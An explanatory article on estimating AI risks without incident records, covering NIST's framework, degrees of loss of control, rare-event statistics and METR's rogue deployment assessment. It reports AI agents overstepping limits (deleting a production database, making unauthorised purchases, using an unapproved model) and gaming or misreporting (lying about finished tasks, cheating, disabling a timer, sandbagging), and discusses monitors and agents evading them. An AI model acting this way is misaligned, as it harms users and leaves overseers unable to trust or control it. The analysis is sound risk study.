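# Measuring AI risks that have no incident history

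## How risk frameworks measure risk, and what a missing record takes away

Measuring an AI risk means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Companies and regulators use these estimates to decide whether to release a system, which safeguards it needs and which problems to deal with first. Most frameworks rely on an incident history, a record of past events of a given kind, to estimate how often such events happen and how severe they are. Some AI risks are unprecedented, meaning that the event has never happened, so they have no incident history. For example, nobody has yet seen AI systems permanently escape human control, so nobody can count how often it happens.

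One prominent example is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released in January 2023 for voluntary use. It has four functions: govern (setting policies and responsibilities), map (identifying a system's risks in the setting where people will use it), measure (analyzing and tracking those risks) and manage (deciding what to do about them). Each function has numbered provisions that describe what an organization should have in place.

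### The definition of risk

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of its framework, defines risk as the "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST adapted the wording from ISO 31000, a general international standard for risk management, and did not specify how to combine the two. The usual method is to multiply them, which gives an expected loss.

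Suppose a company uses an AI system to read 200,000 supplier invoices a year, and last year the system misread 400 of them. The probability of an error is 400 divided by 200,000, or 0.2 percent per invoice. Staff caught 390 of the errors before payment, at a cost of about $40 each in working time. The other ten led to wrong payments, which cost an average of $5,000 each. The year's loss was 390 × $40 + 10 × $5,000 = $65,600, or about 33 cents per invoice. If nothing changes, the company can expect to lose about the same amount next year.

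The probability came from the error count and the magnitude from the accounts, both part of the same record. The estimate is weak for large losses. Four hundred errors are enough to estimate the error rate to within about a tenth either way, but three quarters of the loss came from just ten payments, and ten in one year is compatible with a long-run average of anything from about five to about eighteen. Severe events are usually rarer than mild ones, so a record tends to contain fewer of them. For the worst events it may contain none, which also leaves no losses to average.

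A record also shows what a safeguard is worth. Suppose a clerk who checked every large invoice would have caught eight of the ten wrong payments. Those eight would have cost $40 each, and the yearly loss would have dropped to $25,920. Without a record of the ten payments, the company could still hire the clerk, but it would have to guess how much the clerk reduced the loss.

### Provisions that need data

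NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) first calls for data in Map 5.1, under which an organization documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified. The evidence may come from the system's expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the organization, "or other data". The invoice company could do this in an afternoon. For an irreversible loss of control, neither past uses nor incident reports contain a case. That leaves expected use and "other data", which could include laboratory tests, expert opinion or a theoretical argument. Map 5.1 therefore allows analysts to assess unprecedented risks but gives them no method for doing so, since NIST does not rank the kinds of data or indicate how far to rely on a likelihood based on the weaker ones.

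Under Measure 2.3, organizations measure a system's performance, in numbers or in words, and demonstrate it "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". Good tests can stand in for a missing record. Before it buys the system, the invoice company can run 5,000 old invoices through it and count the mistakes. Since old invoices look much like new ones, the count will be a fair guide. Similar conditions are much harder to create for a serious loss of control, because the system must have enough access and ability to get away from its operators, and a tester who reproduces those conditions faithfully also reproduces some of the danger. NIST warns more generally that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use.

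Measure 2.6 is the most demanding of these provisions. Under it, an organization demonstrates before deployment that the system is safe, that it can fail safely and that its residual risk does not exceed the organization's risk tolerance. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organization will accept to reach its goals, and NIST leaves each organization to set its own. If the invoice company tolerates losses of $30,000 a year, a residual risk of $25,920 a year passes. For an unprecedented risk, the organization has no residual risk figure to compare with its tolerance.

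The safe-failure part of Measure 2.6 has a different problem. The safety metrics NIST lists include real-time monitoring and response times for system failures, and both depend on people still being able to respond. In an irreversible loss of control, people would have lost that ability.

The gap also affects the decisions that follow measurement. Under Manage 1.2, organizations rank risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and available resources. Under Manage 1.4, they document the residual risk to buyers and users, which NIST defines there as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". An organization that cannot measure one of those risks cannot know the total, even if it has measured the rest carefully. Manage 2.3 covers procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk once someone identifies it. These procedures work well for a risk that first appears in an event people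 can recover from.

### Provisions for risks without data

NIST anticipated that some risks would be hard to measure, and *Framing Risk* states that being unable to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is high or low. This is logically sound because a missing measurement reflects the state of our knowledge and tells us nothing about the system. The lack of a number is therefore no reason to treat a risk as negligible or to be alarmed by it. Treating the risk as negligible is the easier mistake to make by accident, because a table that ranks risks by likelihood times impact puts an empty cell at the bottom, just as it would a zero.

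Two provisions apply the principle. Under Measure 1.1, organizations choose metrics for the risks they have mapped, "starting with the most significant AI risks", and document those they will not or cannot measure. Under Measure 3.2, they consider ways to track risks in settings where risks are hard to assess with current techniques or "where metrics are not yet available". An organization that follows both will at least keep a list of its unmeasured risks and review it from time to time.

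That is useful, but it gives little basis for a decision. Measure 1.1 is circular, because an organization must already know which risks are most significant to start with them, and in NIST's terms significance depends partly on likelihood. In Measure 3.2, NIST asks organizations only to consider tracking approaches and gives no example of one. Measure 3.1, the neighboring provision on tracking, covers unanticipated and emergent risks, but the factors it lists for spotting them are intended and actual performance in deployment, so the analyst again needs a record. Neither Measure 1.1 nor Measure 3.2 includes a rule for what to do while a risk stays on the unmeasured list. NIST wants development to stop where catastrophic risks are present, but someone must first judge that they are. NIST also concedes that where questions about risk tolerance remain open, there may be contexts in which "a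 risk management framework is not yet readily applicable".

### The scope of the generative AI profile

In July 2024 the agency applied the framework to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The resulting profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), covers twelve risks, including false statements presented with confidence, leaks of personal data, harmful bias and easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It does not list loss of control. The profile's stated scope explains much of this selection, since it focuses on risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing and leaves out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced future systems.

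The weapons entry shows what NIST accepted as an empirical evidence base. NIST cited a handful of studies, rather than an attack carried out with a chatbot's help, and those studies had found that language models gave minimal assistance beyond an ordinary search engine. Experiments with mostly reassuring results could therefore be enough, without any incident. By that standard, a speculative risk can become an empirical one when someone runs relevant tests, even if the danger itself has not changed. NIST allowed for this and wrote that future updates may add risks.

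NIST had not published a revised version of its risk framework by early December 2026. The current version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), carries a notice that a revision is in progress, and the changes that the White House ordered in July 2025 do not concern measurement. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on September 30, 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. The page's title is new. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that, under an executive order of September 29, federal agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" for the systems that the law still calls AI.

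### Degrees of loss of control

Whether loss of control counts as speculative depends a lot on how the term is defined. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models uses it for the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, reserves it for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Loss of control already happens on a literal reading of the first definition, but it has never happened under the second. Two analysts could therefore look at the same events and disagree about whether there are any incidents to count.

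Researchers at Apollo Research, which studies deception and misaligned goals in AI models, tried to address this by grading scenarios. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. For six of these, they found an existing estimate of the same or a very similar disaster, and for the other six they made rough calculations. They then placed each scenario on two axes, severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun).

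The axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, according to the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that damage of one dollar scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion, the figure for human extinction, scores 100. The team drew its lower boundary at about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. That is the inflation-adjusted form of a $1 billion threshold which the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event. Three degrees result.

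- **Deviation** is an event below the $1.4 billion boundary that causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** is an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is an event of the greatest severity that nobody can ever reverse, such as human extinction. The remaining four scenarios belong here.

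Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees, but a literal reader of the European code would apply it to deviation as well, so it helps to state the degree every time. The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate. For want of better data, they also used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so persistence is not measured independently. A low-cost event that nobody could stop would score low on both axes, as would an equally low-cost event that ended within an hour, although only the first raises a concern about irreversibility.

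Deviation has recorded incidents, and Stix and colleagues give two from 2025. A coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without asking when its user had only wanted it to find the cheapest option. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, also seem to count as deviation.

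US agencies have also begun to define what such a record should hold. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, introduced the term "control incident" in October 2026. In a control incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the actions of an agent hijacked by a hacker do not count. Unauthorized payments and the misuse of physical machines can count, as can computer break-ins. A "control near-miss" stops short of an incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

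These definitions make it possible to count incidents, but the counting has hardly started. The practices are voluntary, and the three agencies left a common method for scoring severity to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, also lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the tasks ahead. Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to calculate how often they occur. The invoice company could calculate an error rate because it knew that the system had read 199,600 invoices correctly. For AI agents, someone would also have to count the tasks completed without an incident.

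Bounded loss of control has no record. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues found that no real event had yet matched the impact of any of the 12 scenarios, the mildest of which was put at about $30 billion. A record could in principle build up, but each entry would be a national disaster or worse. For strict loss of control, a useful record is impossible because there could be no second event, and if the first caused extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

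Estimating the higher degrees from the one that has a record takes more than a count of incidents. To get from the frequency of deleted databases to the frequency of a bounded loss of control, an analyst needs a theory of how the small event grows into the large one. Stix and colleagues suggest that some contained deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse. They also say that control might slip away gradually, with no moment at which anyone could say that it was lost. Such a loss would be hard to record because it would have no date.

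### Known probabilities, unknown probabilities and unknown outcomes

Without an incident record, an analyst may not know how large a risk is, or may not know that it exists. NIST's generative AI profile separates risks "empirically demonstrated in similar contexts" from known risks that are difficult to estimate and from risks that are still unknown.

As long as its system only reads invoices, the company knows what can go wrong and how often it does, so it can calculate the probability of a failure and the margin of error. These figures hold only while conditions stay the same. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) likens each change in a system's abilities, permissions or surroundings to another "roll of the dice".

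Suppose the company now lets the system send payments by itself. The company can name the bad outcome, a large payment to the wrong account, and estimate what it would cost. It doesn't know how often this will happen, because the old error rate was measured when a person could still catch the system's mistakes. A few months of supervised use will probably be enough to estimate the probability, since wrong payments are frequent enough to count and small enough for the company to survive.

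Suppose instead that the company gives a capable agent full access to its accounts, email and supplier contracts, and tells it to cut costs. The managers can list a dozen ways this could go badly, but they have no reason to think the list is complete, so they face an unknown outcome. Even perfect probabilities for the listed items would understate the risk by an unknown amount. Deep uncertainty is the condition in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes.

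The probability of bounded loss of control is unknown, and its outcome is only partly known. Researchers have described some ways it could unfold, such as failures of critical infrastructure or an engineered pandemic, but 28 of the 40 scenarios in the Apollo review were too vague for anyone to quantify the damage.

The magnitude of strict loss of control is easy to state because extinction, as Stix and colleagues note, is the most clear-cut outcome to price. The unknowns are its probability and the path that would lead to it. With a magnitude of $550 trillion, a yearly probability of one in a million gives an expected loss of $550 million a year, below the threshold for a national-level event. A yearly probability of one in a thousand gives $550 billion. An analyst would normally use an incident history to judge which figure is nearer the truth.

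## What can be inferred from the absence of incidents

If an event has had many chances to happen and never has, it is probably rare, and simple statistics can estimate how rare. The estimate is useful only if there have been enough chances and future ones will be similar to past ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose the invoice company lets its system send payments, and none of the first 1,000 goes to the wrong account. Assume that each payment has the same probability p of going to the wrong account, independently of the others. The probability that n payments all go to the right account is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

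A large p would make a clean run of 1,000 payments very unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the 95 percent upper bound, which solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

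p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the error rate after 1,000 payments without a mistake is 0.3 percent. At 200,000 payments a year, that still allows for 600 wrong ones. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the company would need 3 million payments without a mistake, which would take 15 years at its present volume. The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but the company can't tell from the record.

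When trials are few, the approximation is inaccurate and the exact equation gives a very weak upper bound. Suppose capable AI agents have been in wide use for three years without an irreversible loss of control. If each year counts as one trial, the upper bound is 63 percent a year. Ruling out a yearly probability of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years without such an event, and ruling out one in a million would take about 3 million. The expected loss from human extinction differs a thousandfold between those two probabilities, and no feasible wait would show which is closer to the truth.

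### Estimates from an empty record

An analyst who needs a best estimate, and not just an upper bound, has to begin with some belief about p and update it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s events in n trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule of succession estimates the chance of a first failure after n trials without one as 1 in n + 2. After 1,000 payments without an error, the next has a 1 in 1,002 chance of going wrong. After three years of AI agents without an irreversible loss of control, the chance of one in the fourth year is 1 in 5. The rule would give the same figure for any new technology after three years without a disaster. The figure comes mostly from the starting assumption that the chance of a disaster in the first year was one half.

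For events that can happen at any moment, analysts estimate a rate per year, λ. One common starting point is the Jeffreys prior, which gives each possible rate a weight proportional to 1/√λ. It is meant to represent very little knowledge, and it leads to the same conclusions whether the analyst works in events per year or in years per event. If k events happen in T years, the updated weights are proportional to

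λ^(−1/2) × λᵏ × e^(−λT)

and the average rate under those weights is (k + 0.5)/T. With no events the estimate is 0.5/T, and when the first event arrives it jumps to 1.5/T. After ten quiet years, for example, it goes from 0.05 to 0.15 events a year. It would then take another twenty years without a second event to bring it back to 0.05.

A single event therefore triples the estimate of someone who started with almost no information. Someone with a firmer starting belief, equivalent to having seen 10 events in 200 years, would move only from 0.048 to 0.052 on the same evidence. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of human extinction and comparable catastrophes. It concluded that starting beliefs are "disproportionately important" in this field because there is so little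 evidence to correct them.

### Testing software for very rare failures

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Civil airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show, before a program went into service, that it met such a requirement.

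They concluded that testing alone could not. If a tester starts with no particular belief about a program and runs it for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a given time without failing has even odds of running for the same length of time again without failing. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the tester would first have to run the program without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

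A strong starting belief shortens the test, but the conclusion then comes mostly from that belief. In one of the paper's examples, the tester wants to conclude that a program has a 50 percent chance of lasting a million hours, and has time to test it for 1,000. To reach that conclusion, the tester must have put the chance at 46 percent before the test began.

In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would have to wait to see a single failure. If a flight control program has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, one copy will run for an average of 1.14 million years before it fails. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the wait drops to 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way does not help enough. Extrapolating from data on the first six bugs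 in an experimental program, the researchers estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers can also try to build a reliable system from less reliable parts. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each answer. Each version runs once a second and makes one mistake in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the system fails in a given hour is about one in 100 million. If they tend to fail together, it could be as high as 1 percent. Separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so engineers can't assume independence, and proving it takes as much testing as proving that the whole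 system is reliable. The same problem arises when an AI developer uses several models to monitor one agent. If the monitors learned from similar data, multiplying their individual failure rates will make the system look far safer than it is.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that work slowly but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 16 days. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible for more systems, and that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit for all software. They thought the remaining doubt had shifted towards the test itself, including whether the simulation is sound and whether the checking program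 recognizes a wrong answer.

AI agents fit this exception fairly well. A developer can run thousands of copies in simulated offices and computer networks, and can afford 3 million short runs. It is harder to determine whether those runs count as 3 million trials.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI

Copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behavior), so they share the same weaknesses. Suppose the 3 million runs consist of 3,000 different situations, each repeated 1,000 times. If the situation largely determines whether the model misbehaves, the repeats add almost no information and n is closer to 3,000. The upper bound is then one situation in a thousand instead of one run in a million. Shared weaknesses also make failures cluster. A situation that makes one copy misbehave may make thousands misbehave on the same day, after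 a long period without incidents.

The calculations also assume that the system stays the same. Butler and Finelli treated the chance of failure per input as constant and noted that a changing one would need even more testing. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bug fix can introduce a worse bug, so a tester can trust the repaired program only after another long run without failures. AI companies go beyond fixing bugs and replace whole models, often several times a year. A new model may differ from the old one in almost everything it does.

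Some confidence can carry over from one model to the next if the two are similar. Littlewood and Strigini also used the rule of succession for this. If ten earlier models all met a safety standard, the rule gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of meeting it, and so about an 8 percent chance of failing. This estimate is generous because it treats the eleventh model as drawn from the same population as the others. Newer models are usually more capable, and escaping requires capability. A model that could not have copied itself to an outside computer had no chance to escape that way, so its clean record should not count as a trial.

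An agent may have no incidents on record because it had few opportunities to cause one. Suppose an agent has completed 3 million tasks without trying to get around its operators, but only one task in 10,000 gave it a realistic chance to do so. The record contains 300 relevant trials, so the upper bound on the rate of such attempts is 1 percent per opportunity. If the company later gives the same agent broad access to its accounts and servers, so that every task becomes an opportunity, the bound per task rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software. Its reliability in one setting does not predict its reliability in another, because nobody knows how to measure how demanding a setting is.

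Finally, an empty record may mean that incidents happened but nobody noticed them. If observers detect only a tenth of the events, the upper bound is 30/n. The detection rate could be much lower for an agent that hides what it is doing, and a developer can't easily estimate that rate from the cases it caught. Near misses can add some information, but only with a theory that connects them to the larger event.

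### Errors in the argument behind an estimate

Because counting cannot establish a probability of one in a billion, anyone who offers such a figure must be relying on an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that the figure then holds only if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound, with ¬A meaning that it is flawed. The full probability is

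P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, that the argument has a 0.1 percent chance of being flawed, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. Improving the report's estimate to one in a trillion would change nothing, because the chance of a flawed argument sets a floor.

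A 0.1 percent chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cited research which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. In physics, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Beard and colleagues describe a more recent case in which two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza. The two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, so at least one was badly wrong.

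*Probing the Improbable* uses the safety of particle colliders as its main example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists considered whether it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Their main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

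That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the analysis was meant to measure. After the collider had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom reported a gap in the argument. They said the Earth's survival could not count as evidence of safety in the usual way, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

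Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a dangerous black hole. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against the danger. Any black hole would probably evaporate. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, the survival of dense stars showed that it would grow too slowly to matter. Their paper gave no overall probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. If there were a one in a trillion chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one in a trillion chance of disaster in that case, the total probability would be 10⁻²⁴, which is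 10¹⁶ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk would have to be if society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people on Earth at the time, the second term of the formula would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought such a low figure needed its own supporting argument, and they had not found one.

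The method's weakness is that P(X | ¬A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is usually a guess. A flawed argument does not make disaster likely, so someone who thinks the risk would be one in a billion even without the argument can enter that number and get one in a billion back. The correction therefore replaces a precise figure with a question that may be just as hard to answer, but it still improves on the report's figure because it makes the guess explicit.

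If a middling risk estimate rests on a flawed argument, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher. But if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. Some safety claims are still useful after this correction. A second, independent argument lowers the chance that all the arguments are flawed, which is why the three defenses of the Large Hadron Collider are stronger together. How much stronger depends on how independent they are, since arguments that share a theory can fail together, as separately written programs can.

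Correcting a risk estimate for the chance that its underlying argument is flawed matters most when a developer claims that an AI catastrophe is practically impossible. It matters less for higher estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities of AI disaster that people put forward are "very far from tiny", and a 0.1 percent chance of error barely changes an estimate of 10 percent. An argument about a large AI model also deserves less trust than one about particle physics, because no theory predicts a model's behavior with comparable accuracy. If the chance of a flaw is 10 percent and the risk given a flaw is one in a thousand, the total risk is at least one in 10,000, whatever the developer calculates.

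### The anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom's objection to the collider argument applies to any catastrophe that would leave no observers. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people who estimate such risks from history will systematically underestimate them, because every observer's past must be free of extinction, however dangerous it was. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have survived to observe.

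Their example involves supervolcanoes. Suppose that an eruption happens in half of all periods and that life survives an eruption only 10 percent of the time. In histories where life has survived, eruptions are unusually rare, because most histories with many eruptions have ended. Among the surviving histories, the frequency of eruptions per period is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

The true rate is 5.5 times as high, so an observer who trusts the geological record would seem to be making a serious mistake.

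In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but argues that the conclusion leaves out half of the evidence. Given that life has survived, a low count of eruptions does suggest that the true rate is higher than the count. But survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, because life would probably have ended if eruptions were common. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observer's estimate of the rate should be close to the recorded frequency.

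Suppose life has survived 11 periods with one eruption, and an observer wants to know whether eruptions occur in 1 in 2 periods or 1 in 11. Life has a 0.14 percent chance of surviving 11 periods at the high rate and a 39 percent chance at the low one, so survival favors the low rate by about 280 to 1. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption favors the high rate by about 4 to 1. Together, these two facts favor the low rate by about 72 to 1. An observer who ignored the shadow and compared only the chances of one eruption in 11 periods would get the same answer.

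Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen the Earth destroyed, so anthropic shadow does not affect her, and she would estimate the rate of eruptions from their frequency. An observer on Earth with the same records has the same evidence about volcanoes. Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ just because the observer on Earth could not have seen a different outcome. An earlier online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a planet whose sky changes color after a catastrophe. The inhabitants learn nothing about the risk from the color that they could not already learn from their historical record.

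The reply depends on the assumption that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way, even when the outcome affects how many observers will exist. Thomas holds this view but expects disagreement. Some philosophers would start from a person who does not yet know who or where they are, which can give different results. One advantage of Thomas's position is that people can reason normally about coin tosses without first working out how many observers each toss might create.

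If Thomas is right, the RHIC safety argument did not have the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom reported, and their correction was mistaken. Whether or not he is right, a published argument about the collider contained an error that specialists overlooked for years. That supports the general warning from Ord and colleagues, even if their example turns out to be wrong.

The dispute over whether survival counts as ordinary evidence matters much more for asteroids and volcanoes, whose records go back millions of years, than for AI. Even if it does count, three years of survival leave an upper bound of 63 percent on the annual probability of an irreversible loss of control. A bounded loss of control would leave plenty of people to record it, so its absence so far is evidence on either view, but that record is also only three years long.

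## Tests on AI models before any harm has occurred

Three years without a disaster support only weak conclusions, so developers and outside testers also put AI models into staged situations and record what the models do.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers give the model a task, tools and as much help as they can, then check whether it succeeds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, describes one such test, MirrorCode, in its *Progress Report* (2026). The model has to recreate a complex program without seeing the original code, and current models can finish versions that would take a person weeks.

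A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A tester might set an impossible programming task and see whether the model reports that it failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such a task in 29 percent of samples, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk. The rates for the two models before it were 7 and 10 percent.

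How often a model acts on a tendency, such as cheating, depends on the situation. Companies usually report that their models rarely cheat, but METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. To predict how often a model will cheat in real use, an analyst also has to know how often people will give it tasks that hard.

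### From a test score to a probability of harm

Suppose a developer wants to know how likely its agents are to escape to outside computers and cause a disaster from there. It gives a model 100 tasks that require some of the necessary skills, and the model completes 20. The developer has to make five assumptions to turn that score into a probability of disaster.

1. The score reflects the model's real ability. Poor instructions or missing tools can hold a model back, and a model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.
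2. The tasks resemble the real act. An escaped agent would have to go unnoticed for a long time, and a task that lasts an afternoon doesn't test that.
3. The model would try to escape about as often in real use as it does in staged situations.
4. The company's safeguards work as well against this model as the company believes.
5. An escape would lead to disaster about as often as the developer's theory predicts.

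Suppose the model also gets 1,000 staged chances to escape and takes none of them. By the rule of three, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as 0.3 percent per chance. The developer expects its agents to have a million real chances a year. It believes that safeguards would stop 99 attempts in 100 and that one escape in 10,000 would end in disaster. The expected number of disasters per year could then be as high as

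1,000,000 × 0.003 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.003

which is about a 0.3 percent chance of a disaster. If one escape in 100 ended in disaster, the chance would be about 26 percent. A test supplied the 0.003 on the left-hand side, and the developer's judgment supplied the rest.

A developer can skip most other tests if a model plainly lacks the ability to cause the harm. A model that fails an easy version of a task will almost certainly fail the hard one, so its tendencies and the company's safeguards hardly matter. Passing the easy version doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer use the simplest argument for safety, that the model lacks the ability. 80,000 Hours points out that until 2026, companies could argue that their agents were too unreliable to run a rogue deployment, regardless of the agents' tendencies. That argument is now weaker, so companies have to rely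 more on evidence about tendencies and safeguards, which is harder to get.

### METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the most thorough attempt to gather all of this evidence. It examines whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run on their own without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared confidential information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

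METR assessed whole companies because a company may use a model heavily before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and because the safeguards belong to the company. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards).

To assess what AI agents can do, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the AI companies' own experience. When progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given four days, internet access and $5,000, and told to make as much money as possible. It made no money in four runs.

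To assess motive, METR relied more on incidents that companies had published or reported privately, and on cheating in its own tests, than on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of bad behavior, to which it gave little weight. It rated each incident for how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, disabled the timer. Another, told to use a particular AI model, found that the account had run out of credit and used a free model from the internet instead.

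An agent that will break rules to finish a task has a reason to take extra computing resources. Finishing a task is a much more ordinary motive than a wish for power, and METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality and had weaknesses.

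METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not make them robust, because they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running while the company seriously tried to shut it down. On Stix and colleagues' scale, a small rogue deployment that the company soon stopped would normally count as a deviation. METR expected robust deployments to become much more plausible within months and planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

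A company can use these conclusions to identify which weaknesses to fix, but "plausibly" is not a probability that it could compare with a risk tolerance. The reassuring half of the finding also depends largely on the agents' poor judgment, which companies are trying hard to correct because it makes their products less useful.

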